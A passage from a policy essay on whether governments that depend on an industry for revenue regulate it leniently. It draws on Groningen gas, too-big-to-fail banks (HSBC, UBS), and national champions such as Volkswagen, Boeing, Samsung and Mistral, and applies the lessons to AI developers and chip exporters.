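| Norway | More than 10% of GDP in 2004 | Resource directorate | Separate safety authority in 2004 |

Dependence alone does not explain how strict the four countries' safety rules were. Norway was the most dependent and the United States the least, but the more dependent countries tended to have stricter rules. Four countries are far too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to rule out the claim that a heavily dependent state cannot regulate the industry it depends on.

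Economic theory supports separating revenue work from safety work. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, and one remedy is to give the two kinds of work to different people. Safety work is harder to measure than monthly revenue because its results are visible only when it fails. GasTerra's bonuses for selling close to the limit are almost a textbook example of rewarding the measurable task.

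Separating safety regulation from revenue can also make disagreements public. When one ministry weighs revenue against safety, it can decide in an internal memo, as happened in The Hague in the autumn of 2012. If a regulator publishes its own advice, a minister who rejects it has to do so publicly. SodM's advice of January 2013 did not stop production that year, but parliament and the courts could use it against the ministry.

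The Dutch case also shows two limits to what a separate regulator can do. Dijsselbloem, the finance minister, did not run the ministry that supervised SodM, but he still obtained a higher production limit. Wherever a government places its inspectors, the cabinet has to settle their dispute with the finance minister. A separate regulator may also lack information. Harry van der Meijden, who headed SodM from 2014, testified that he did not want to know how much gas the country needed, in case it swayed his judgment of what was safe. This kept him neutral, but it also meant he could not contradict the ministry when it claimed that deeper cuts would endanger the supply.

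Few researchers have tested separation statistically. Carrigan's book comes closest. Using scores that George W. Bush's White House gave federal programs, he found that regulators with other duties performed worse on average than agencies that only regulated. The scores measured planning and management as well as results, and they did not count accidents. Congress also tends to give several jobs to agencies in complicated fields, and those agencies might score badly under any design. Still, the finding is more credible because Carrigan rejects the popular story about the MMS.

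Thurber, Hults and Heller, in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), compared ten oil-producing countries to see whether Norway's division of roles helped elsewhere. It worked well in Norway, where the civil service was capable and parties competed for power. Some countries without those advantages, such as Angola, did better by concentrating authority in one organization, since they had too few experts to staff several. The study measured how well each country's oil sector performed, not how safe it was. The finding about scarce experts probably matters less for South Korea or the Netherlands than for a country setting up its first AI regulator with a dozen qualified people.

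These histories are a biased sample because they come from disasters, such as Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, and any inquiry into a disaster will find a flaw in the organization that failed to prevent it. Agencies that combined both roles for decades without a catastrophe, as the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate did between 1980 and 2004, attract no inquiries. A fair test would compare serious accidents per hour worked under both arrangements, in places that changed and places that did not. Major accidents are so rare that even this test might take decades to give an answer.

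In 2013, largely in response to Deepwater Horizon, the European Union required member states to keep offshore safety regulation separate from licensing and revenue collection. The rule did not apply to the Groningen gas field, which is on land.

Governments can decide whether to separate AI safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue before a disaster happens. South Korea's trade ministry celebrates each month's chip exports and also licenses sales of strategic goods abroad. The United States has gone further by taking a cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, so an official who refuses a license on safety grounds also turns down money for the Treasury.

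## Banks that governments could not let fail

A government that depends on oil or gas fears losing revenue, whereas one with a large bank fears having to pay for a rescue. The bank's collapse can block payments, cut off credit to ordinary businesses and bring down other banks, so the government may rescue it if it fails. The government may also hesitate to punish or constrain the bank while it is still healthy. People call both effects "too big to fail", but one can occur without the other. HSBC took no capital from the British government in the 2008 crisis, yet four years later British officials lobbied American officials on its behalf. Switzerland arranged the rescue of a bank in 2023 and then began to tighten its banking rules.

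### What the expectation of a rescue is worth

Lenders charge a bank extra interest to cover the chance of losing their money. Let p be the yearly chance that the bank fails, L the share of the debt that lenders would then lose, and r the chance that the government steps in and repays them. The extra interest should be about p × L × (1 − r), so the expected rescue saves the bank

p × L × r

a year on each dollar it borrows. If p is 2%, L is 40% and r is 75%, lenders ask for 0.2% instead of 0.8%. The bank saves 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $6 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt. This subsidy appears in no budget.

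The International Monetary Fund (IMF 2014) estimated in three ways how much large banks save on borrowing because investors expect governments to help them. It compared the interest on large banks' bonds with that on other banks' bonds, though it considered this the least reliable method. It also compared banks' credit ratings with and without an allowance for government help. The third, more elaborate method used share prices to calculate what insurance against a bank's default ought to cost. Shareholders usually lose their money even in a rescue, so share prices mainly reflect the chance of failure. If the insurance sells for less than the calculated price, the difference measures the help that investors expect.

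| Region | Funding advantage of large banks, 2013 (basis points) | Yearly value to global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | $90–300 billion |

Source: IMF.

The advantage had fallen from its peak in the crisis. In the United States, it dropped around when Congress debated and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened bank regulation. In Europe, one estimate of it rose again in 2012, during the government debt crisis, before declining.

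*Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a less certain answer for American banks. GAO built 42 statistical models to compare the bond costs of a bank with $1 trillion in assets and a similar one with $10 billion. In all 42, the larger bank had lower costs in 2008, by between 17 and 630 basis points, according to Senate testimony by the GAO director responsible for the work (Evans, 2014). For 2013, the larger bank had higher costs in 30 models and lower costs in 12, with estimates ranging from 196 basis points lower to 63 higher.

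The saving also shrinks when banks become safer, so the change doesn't by itself show that investors had stopped expecting rescues. If p falls from 2% to 0.2% in the example above, the saving falls from 60 basis points to 6, even though everyone still expects a rescue. GAO tested for this by assuming that credit risk in 2013 was as high as in 2008. Most models again showed an advantage for the larger bank, so much of the subsidy might have returned in another crisis. Fewer models showed an advantage than for 2008 itself, so investors had probably come to expect somewhat less help.

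After 2008, governments required the largest banks to hold more capital and drew up plans for "resolution", in which a failing bank's shareholders and lenders bear the losses while its essential services continue. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, assessed these reforms in a 2020 consultation draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms*. It found that large banks' funding advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis. Results based on bond prices conflicted, and the European Union sample showed no advantage even before 2008.

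The draft's most persuasive comparison is between a bank holding company and its subsidiaries. Both depend on the same business, so the size or risk of the whole group cannot explain why investors treat their debts differently. Under most resolution plans, the holding company's lenders take losses first. Since 2014, insurance against the holding company's default has become more expensive relative to insurance against its subsidiaries' default, which makes sense if investors think the government might really impose those losses.

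The FSB also found that the advantage tended to be larger where banks made up a larger share of the economy and where the government had little debt and could better afford a rescue. Both patterns are what one would expect if investors believe that a state dependent on its banks will rescue them when it can.

The FSB's final report (2021) concluded that the reforms had benefited society. But few large banks had failed by then, so the evidence was mostly indirect, and governments had supported the whole economy through the pandemic. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, the economist Martin Hellwig (2021) argued that too-big-to-fail was "still with us". He thought the FSB's draft undervalued shareholders' capital, which also spares a bank from having to sell assets after a loss.

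### The HSBC settlement

HSBC, a London-based bank, did not need rescuing when it admitted on December 11, 2012, that it had let at least $881 million of drug money pass through its American subsidiary. It also admitted that for years it had concealed payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. The bank agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for five years on condition that HSBC improved its controls, and it prosecuted no employees.

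*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision not to prosecute HSBC from internal Treasury emails. By early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended that HSBC plead guilty. On September 10 the British finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and copied the US Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting such a bank could have "very serious implications for financial and economic stability", and complained that British banks were paying more than comparable American ones. The next day Britain's bank regulator told the American agencies that HSBC was the second most systemically important bank in the world, and that even a threat to its US charter could cause a global financial disaster.

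A guilty plea would have obliged the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. Prosecutors therefore could not make the punishment only slightly harsher than a fine, because the next step carried some chance of shutting HSBC out of the American banking system.

In November Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but the bank negotiated changes for another month. Under the first version, any executive who failed a compliance review would lose the whole year's bonus. The final version applied this rule only to senior executives and made the penalty optional.

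Holder told a Senate committee in March 2013 that some banks had become so large "that it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". A day later a Treasury official, David Cohen, testified that the Justice Department had asked the Treasury how a criminal case against HSBC might affect the financial system, and that the Treasury had replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. In May, Holder said that people had misconstrued his remarks and that "banks are not too big to jail."

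The committee never formally adopted its Republican staff's report, and The Independent advised readers to treat the conclusions cautiously because of their partisan purpose. The staff also had the Treasury's records but not the Justice Department's, so they could more easily show what other officials feared than why Holder decided as he did. But Osborne's letter and the testimony of Holder and Cohen are on the record regardless of the staff's motives, and together they show that officials worried about a disaster whose likelihood the Treasury could not estimate.

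Prosecutors had a precedent in Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that fell apart after its indictment in 2002. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff later looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none, although prosecutors may have spared the fragile ones. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States in 2014, but regulators let them keep their licenses and both stayed in business. The danger in HSBC's case may have depended largely on whether prosecutors and regulators planned a plea together.

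The HSBC episode fits the predictions that exposed states oppose restraint abroad and that large firms benefit mainly from weak enforcement, since the laws HSBC broke were strict. British officials did not get everything they wanted, because HSBC still paid nearly $2 billion, a penalty they thought excessive. One case cannot show how often such pressure works.

### Switzerland and UBS

In March 2023 customers were pulling money out of Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank. Over a weekend the government arranged for the largest, UBS, to buy it for 3 billion francs, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses. The authorities had prepared a resolution plan of the kind that the FSB recommends, but they chose the merger. (UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it.)

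The takeover left UBS with about $1.7 trillion of assets at the end of 2023, nearly twice Switzerland's annual GDP, so the rescue made the country more exposed to the next failure. The United States did something similar in 2008, when the government supported JPMorgan Chase's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, according to the IMF.

Switzerland, too, applied its special rules for large banks less strictly than they were written. It adopted the rules after rescuing UBS in 2008, but a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the financial regulator had granted Credit Suisse generous relief from its capital requirements in 2017, and that this had hidden how weak the bank was.

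The current dispute is over how much capital UBS's Swiss parent company must hold against its foreign subsidiaries. Capital is money from shareholders that the bank can use like any other money but does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses. Suppose the parent values a subsidiary at $100 million and has backed it with $60 million of capital, roughly the old proportion, and $40 million of debt. If it has to sell the subsidiary for $30 million in a crisis, it loses $70 million. That loss uses up the $60 million and takes another $10 million from the capital that protects the Swiss business. If the parent had backed the subsidiary with $90 million of capital, $20 million would be left.

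The government proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries with 100% capital, and UBS campaigned against the plan. Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said it would be "bearable" to meet some of the new requirement with AT1 bonds, according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). A bank in trouble can stop repaying these bonds, and they cost it less than shareholders' money.

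On September 23, 2026, the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, rejected both that compromise and the government's figure. It voted 29 to 16 to set the requirement at 90%, all of it in shareholders' money, as trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reports. UBS estimated that this would add about $16 billion to the parent bank's capital requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). That is about 1% of the assets UBS held at the end of 2023. Bilanz's *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026) judged that parliament had defied the bank's lobbying but put Swiss competitiveness at risk.

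Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, explains that UBS could keep more of its profits to build up the capital or shrink its international business. People also wondered whether the bank would move abroad, as the title suggests. Charles Lindblom's argument that governments fear the loss of business investment applies well here, except that some of what UBS threatens is what its regulators want, because shrinking abroad would leave Switzerland with a smaller bank to rescue. By contrast, an AI developer that moved abroad would take jobs and tax payments with it and leave Switzerland just as exposed to a dangerous model.

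The economic committee of the National Council, the larger chamber, backed the 90% rule on November 24 by 13 votes to 12, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*. The bankers' association attacked the decision the same day and warned of damage far beyond UBS, as *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026) reports. UBS shares fell only slightly, according to *Lex UBS* (2026), although investors may have expected the result. In late November 2026, more than three and a half years after Credit Suisse collapsed, the rule was still a bill. The full National Council still had to decide on it, and Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures.

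That the Swiss parliament came this close to overruling a bank so much larger than the country's economy is good evidence that dependence does not always produce leniency. But Switzerland is a weaker test than the bank's size suggests. A bank's assets indicate how much damage its failure could do, and the country's income from the bank is far smaller. Restraint is attractive when a state would risk a small income to avoid a large loss. South Korea depends on chips for income, so it would have much more to give up.

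### Could an AI company be too big to fail?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help the company finance its chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying that the word had muddied her point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the company had or wanted such a guarantee. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios in *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed.

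In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*). By then, large technology companies had committed to spending nearly $2.4 trillion on AI.

A government's denial that it would rescue a company is weak evidence, because the government would issue it whether or not it meant to keep its word. Market prices are more informative, as they were for banks. Stanciuc reports that the cost of insuring against a default by Nvidia reached a record after the company announced a series of AI deals. Lenders who felt sure of a rescue would have had little reason to pay more for that insurance.

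AI companies do resemble banks in how they could pass losses to one another. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes circular deals in which a chipmaker invests in a developer, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Companies also borrow against the chips. Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment firm PGIM, told Axios that if OpenAI faltered and orders fell, the chips would lose value and the loans against them would look unsafe. He thought that perhaps half of AI capital spending might stop, but he did not expect the government to step in.

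Ordinary savers are exposed as well. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, invest money for pension plans and life insurers. Ramzanali also cites an estimate that a fall in share prices like the one after 2000 could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Jason Furman's simulation of an end to the boom predicts much less damage, though it may understate the harm from a financial crisis.

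AI developers lack the feature that makes banks so fragile. A bank owes its depositors money that they can withdraw at any moment, and it has lent much of that money out for years. Once some depositors leave, the others have good reason to hurry, and a sound bank can fail in days. Officials then have a weekend to decide, and a rescue is the quickest way to get through Monday. OpenAI's investors cannot ask for their money back on demand. The company could run short of cash when nobody will refinance its debts, but that would usually take months, which is long enough for a bankruptcy court to take charge. (Banks that had lent heavily to AI companies could still suffer a run of their own.)

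An AI company's bankruptcy would also leave behind usable assets. A failed bank's main assets are loans, which are hard to value in a panic, whereas a data center works just as well under a new owner. The fiber-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the 1990s kept carrying traffic after many of those companies went bankrupt. AI chips lose their value much sooner than cables, so they would lose some of it during a long court case. A judge who has to get the best price for creditors might also sell a powerful model to a buyer with poor security, and a government might have to intervene for that reason even if it did not care about the shareholders.

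A government can keep a failing company's services running without rescuing its owners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American regulators protected every depositor and let the shareholders lose their investment. Ramzanali wants Congress to refuse bailouts for AI companies and to turn abandoned data centers into a public computing service. If the government does help a company, he wants the public to receive something comparable in return, such as shares. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges officials to prepare now to resist the demands for help that a crash would bring.

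Refusing every rescue also carries a risk. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that the strongest companies could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act beforehand. The survivors would then be harder to let fail, as UBS became after it absorbed Credit Suisse. Sacks's argument that other developers can replace one that fails holds only while there are several developers.

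None of these proposals deals with the hesitation to punish, which matters more for safety rules. Suppose that hospitals and thousands of businesses run on one developer's model and a regulator finds it dangerous. An order to withdraw the model would hurt them at once, and the developer and its customers would complain to ministers, as British officials did to American prosecutors about HSBC. This could happen even if the developer is profitable and will never need public money. The HSBC case suggests that governments should plan for this beforehand. A regulator that can suspend one capability, or give customers time to switch to another model, has options that are stronger than a fine but less disruptive than an immediate shutdown.

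### Why dependence can also favor early rules

In the simple model, a rule is worth adopting if q × D exceeds c × s, and D, the cost of a disaster, does not depend on s, the industry's share of GDP. When the disaster is the collapse of the industry itself, it does. If a collapse would destroy k years' worth of the industry's income, D equals k × s, and s appears on both sides and cancels:

q × k > c

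Suppose that a limit on borrowing costs AI companies 2% of their income each year and lowers the yearly chance of a collapse by one percentage point, and that a collapse would destroy three years of income. The limit prevents an expected loss equal to 3% of a year's income, which is more than it costs. Both figures are shares of the industry's income, so a state that earns 20% of GDP from AI should accept the limit as readily as one that earns 5%. If the collapse of a larger industry would also damage more of the rest of the economy, the loss would be greater relative to the industry's income, and the more dependent state would have the stronger reason to act.

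This argument supports rules that make a financial collapse less likely, such as limits on loans secured by chips or a duty to disclose circular deals. Such rules do not count as restraint, though a limit on debt would slow the construction of data centers. The argument supports tests for dangerous models only if an accident with one would make the industry collapse, for instance because customers left or governments banned its products. In that case, a country that exports chips would have a financial interest in the safety of models built in other countries.

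The effect of a debt limit also depends on when it is imposed. Before companies have borrowed heavily, it slows their growth somewhat. Late in a boom, it may force them to sell assets and cancel orders, setting off the crash it was meant to prevent. A president who fears a fall in the stock market, as Donald Trump reportedly does, therefore has reason to want such limits early but to resist them once share prices depend on borrowing. The American and Swiss governments mostly tightened their bank rules after a collapse, when voters had seen the damage. Ramzanali wants Congress to debate its response to an AI crash before one happens, because lawmakers who start afterward tend to drop any reform that takes time to work out.

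## How governments treat their national champions

Home bias is the tendency to punish foreign companies more harshly than domestic ones. George Osborne described it in 2012 when he complained that British banks were paying more than American ones for comparable offenses. A government might be lenient with its own companies because it needs their income, because it is proud of them, or because their executives have contacts in government. This bias is easiest to look for in fines, since prosecutors publish the amounts.

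### Fines for foreign and domestic companies

In *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (2011), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at the University of Virginia, analyzed 1,011 US federal convictions of companies from 2001 to 2010. The 142 foreign firms paid an average fine of $38.1 million, compared with $7.5 million for domestic firms. After he controlled for the type of crime and whether a firm was publicly traded, the foreign fine was about 22 times as large, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 41.

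The figure of 22 depends heavily on how Garrett's regression treats cases with no fine. The regression models the logarithm of the fine, and zero has no logarithm, so he added one dollar to every fine to keep the 135 cases that had no fine. On that scale, the step from no fine to $1 million is as large as the step from $1 million to $1 trillion, so a modest difference in how often firms pay anything becomes a very large multiple.

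The political scientist Cornelia Woll avoided this problem by examining separately whether firms paid a fine and how large it was. In newer data, Woll (2022) found in *Corporate Prosecutions* that foreign firms were 14.8 percentage points more likely to pay a fine, and that among firms that did pay, the foreign fine was 6.6 times as large. Comparable figures show no clear increase in the gap over time, although Woll writes that it quadrupled in a decade, from 7 to 28. The 7 is roughly the ratio between Garrett's simple averages, while the 28 comes from a regression like the one that gave him 22.

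Even the figure of 6.6 may not reflect leniency toward American firms. Woll's data do not include a company's revenue or assets, and a fine proportionate to Siemens's size would bankrupt most listed companies. Garrett does not claim that prosecutors treat similar firms differently. Investigating a crime abroad is expensive, so prosecutors probably pursue foreign firms only for serious offenses, while they charge domestic firms for minor ones too. Foreign firms would then pay more on average even if prosecutors ignored nationality. *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* supports this explanation, since it found that penalties for bribing foreign officials rose with the seriousness of the bribe. However, *Severity of US sanctions against foreign firms* (Kuvvet, 2022) found that foreign firms paid $43.3 million more on average in the same kind of case, after controlling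 for other factors.

Cohen and Li (2021), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, followed 8,677 multinational companies from 1985 to 2017. In the year before a state's Senate election, foreign companies with subsidiaries there were 23% more likely to face an American bribery case, while comparable American companies saw no increase. Enforcement came eight years after the bribery on average, so there is no reason to expect more serious offenses to be prosecuted just before elections. The cases brought before elections also looked weaker, with smaller penalties for each dollar of bribes. The extra cases fell mostly on foreign firms that had created few jobs in the state, which suggests that employing voters protects a company even if it is foreign.

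The European Commission, the EU's executive, seems to show less of this bias. *Enforcement of Anticollusion Laws against Domestic and Foreign Firms* (Cremieux and Snyder, 2016) found that the United States fined foreign firms significantly more than its own for price-fixing, while EU fines did not differ significantly by nationality. *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (Bradford, 2023) likewise reports no sign of systematic protectionism in more than 5,000 mergers notified to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. These findings fit the prediction that independent regulators are less lenient, since the Commission's officials do not answer to the voters of any one country. But the EU leaves much of its enforcement to national governments, which in 2015 were responsible for checking whether cars complied with EU rules.

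### Volkswagen

On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars had the software, most of them in Europe and only about half a million in the United States. Yet the evidence came from the United States, where researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of moving cars and California's air regulator followed up on their findings.

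European officials had good reason to look. The European Parliament's inquiry, which Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017), in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, wrote up, found that governments and the Commission had known since at least 2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. No authority in Europe searched for cheating software before September 2015. A carmaker could choose which of 28 national authorities approved a model, and it also chose and paid the firm that tested it. An authority that asked awkward questions could lose the work to another country. (Critics of Ireland's data regulator make a similar complaint about technology companies.)

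The design of the road test was also lenient. A 2007 law had set the limit for newer diesel cars at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. Industry representatives made up more than half of the working group that developed the test, and they slowed the work by reopening settled questions. When governments approved the test in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, they let cars emit 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) at first and 1.5 times the limit (120 milligrams) later.

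Eleven governments had opposed a stricter proposal from the Commission, including France and Italy but also Slovakia, Hungary and Romania, where most car factories belong to foreign companies. Germany is not on the inquiry's list of opponents. Jobs in car plants are a more plausible explanation of Slovakia's position than national pride.

By early 2017, no EU government had fined a carmaker over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The Commission had begun legal action against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for failing to impose penalties like those in the United States, according to DW's *EU legal action over VW scandal* (2016). The German transport ministry replied that it had acted at once against illegal software, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Dobrindt rejects European Commission accusations* (2016). The ministry had a point, since Germany's vehicle authority had ordered a recall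 of 2.4 million Volkswagens in October 2015, although the European Parliament's inquiry wrote that all recalls had been voluntary.

Ownership may have mattered too. The state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the supervisory board. In October 2015 the premier, Stephan Weil, let the company review a draft of his statement to the state parliament about the scandal.

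American prosecutors and German courts ended most of the leniency. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. Prosecutors in Braunschweig fined it €1 billion in 2018, and Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2020 that it had to compensate buyers. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud. The EU also changed its system, and since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

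Cummins, an engine maker from Indiana, is an unusually close comparison for judging whether the United States was tough on Volkswagen because it was foreign. In 2023 Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion over emission-cheating software in pickup trucks, more than Volkswagen's civil penalty, but it faced no criminal charge. The offenses still differed, because Volkswagen's employees had lied to investigators and destroyed documents.

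### Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The weakness of this arrangement is that Boeing pays the people who check its work. The practice is decades old and saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists. Europe's regulator relies on Airbus's engineers in a similar way.

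Boeing rushed to launch the 737 MAX in 2011 because airlines were ordering a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without clearly telling the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, who agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. A 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee also describes FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

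In October 2018 Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Three weeks later a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the EU did so the day after that. The United States grounded it on March 13, after most other countries had.

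Part of this was deception rather than leniency. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. The deception might have fooled a stricter agency too, although delegation left the FAA with fewer people who could notice it. The FAA's decision after the first crash is harder to excuse, because by then it had its own estimate of the danger.

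After two planes crashed, the FAA became much stricter. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, even though Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said in January 2020 that Boeing's troubles could cut that year's growth by half a percentage point. Jason Furman's model predicts the same reduction in the first year after an end to the AI boom. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and to review new safety-critical systems itself before delegating any of the work. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 planes a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

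That cap, a binding safety limit on the output of one of America's largest exporters, shows that governments do sometimes restrain such companies. The Justice Department was gentler, agreeing in 2021 to defer prosecution of Boeing in exchange for $2.5 billion, of which only $244 million was a criminal fine. After the panel blew out, the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing offered to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the department dropped the case in return for about $1.1 billion in further payments and investment. A regulator can adjust a production cap as a company's work improves, whereas a conviction might have threatened Boeing's government contracts, much as a guilty plea threatened HSBC's American charter.

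### Samsung

Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, went to prison in January 2021 on a two-and-a-half-year sentence for bribery in a case that involved former President Park Geun-hye. The government paroled him that August, during a global chip shortage, and the justice minister cited the "national economic situation", according to DW's *Samsung's Lee Jae-yong to be released early on parole* (2021). A year later, President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned Lee along with the chairman of the Lotte group and other business leaders. The new justice minister said they would lead growth through "technology investment and job creation" (Jung, 2022). The pardon was largely symbolic because Lee was already free, according to DW's *Samsung boss receives presidential pardon* (2022), but it lifted a five-year restriction on his employment, according to The Vibes' *Samsung boss gets presidential pardon from S. Korea*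 (2022).

No other case in this section ties leniency to dependence so openly. Two governments from opposing parties publicly gave the same economic reason, and both used powers the law gave them. The reason was weak. KED Global's *Samsung's Lee reinstated; big moves in store for top conglomerate* compares Samsung Electronics' 2021 sales of 280 trillion won with a national budget of 608 trillion won, but sales include foreign production and the cost of parts. Those sales were also a company record at the time, even though Lee spent seven months of that year in prison.

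Korean courts have often treated the heads of chaebols, the family-run business groups that dominate the economy, in the same way. ProMarket describes a "three-five rule", under which the judge gives a three-year sentence, the longest that can be suspended in Korea, and suspends it for five years. *What Constitutes "Too Big to Jail"?* (Choi, Kang and Lee, 2018) covers 252 prominent corporate offenders. After controls for lawyer quality and other factors, those from chaebols received suspended sentences 9.9% more often than other offenders, and their prison terms were 19 months shorter. The bias was strongest for the ten largest groups. Much of it came from cases in which one company in a group had illegally helped another, because judges tended to accept that the defendant had acted for the group and not for personal gain.

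Investors seem to have expected this leniency. In *Too Big to Jail? Company Status and Judicial Bias in an Emerging Market*, Choi, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2016) studied managers whom prosecutors accused of embezzlement or breach of duty between 2004 and 2008. When the manager worked outside the large groups, the company lost about a quarter of its market value on the news, and three-quarters of those convicted eventually lost their posts. Neither happened at companies in the large groups. These Korean studies are better evidence about champions than the American comparisons of fines, because all the defendants faced the same courts and differed mainly in the importance of their employers.

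Courts did reverse an earlier act of leniency toward Lee. An appeals court suspended his sentence in 2018, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2019, after mass protests had helped bring down Park, and the retrial sent him to prison. The pardon then undid much of what the courts had achieved, and it has not been reversed. Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, had been treated similarly. He received a suspended sentence in August 2009, and the president at the time pardoned him by Christmas.

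The pardon shows that Korean ministers would accept economic need as a reason to set aside an executive's punishment for bribery. It does not show what they would do if a company's product put lives at risk. A government could free the head of Samsung and still refuse the company a license to export memory chips.

### The EU's AI Act and the hope of a champion

Officials treated Volkswagen, Boeing and Samsung leniently when all three were earning large sums for their countries. In 2023, three governments tried to shield European AI developers from regulation, although those developers were earning almost nothing.

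The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

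France was promoting Mistral, a Paris company then seven months old, whose advisers included the former digital minister Cédric O. Mistral had released one model, free of charge. Germany had smaller hopes for Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg. In the simple cost-benefit model, a country with almost no AI income gives up almost nothing by accepting a rule. The French government's position makes more sense if ministers counted the income they hoped for. If they also doubted that the rule would do much to prevent a disaster, the break-even share could be as low as the 1.5% of GDP in the earlier example, and an optimistic minister could easily imagine an industry of that size. Such a hope is a convenient argument against regulation because trade statistics can't disprove it.

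The three governments had other reasons. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model rather than in the model itself, and they feared relying on American suppliers. Italy took the same position even though it had no developer comparable to Mistral.

They lost the main argument. The December 2023 compromise on the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of the training data. If training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented, but France voted for the text in February 2024. The threshold made the text easier for France to accept, since it probably covered OpenAI's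 GPT-4 and no European model. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard France present the company as an alternative to American technology.

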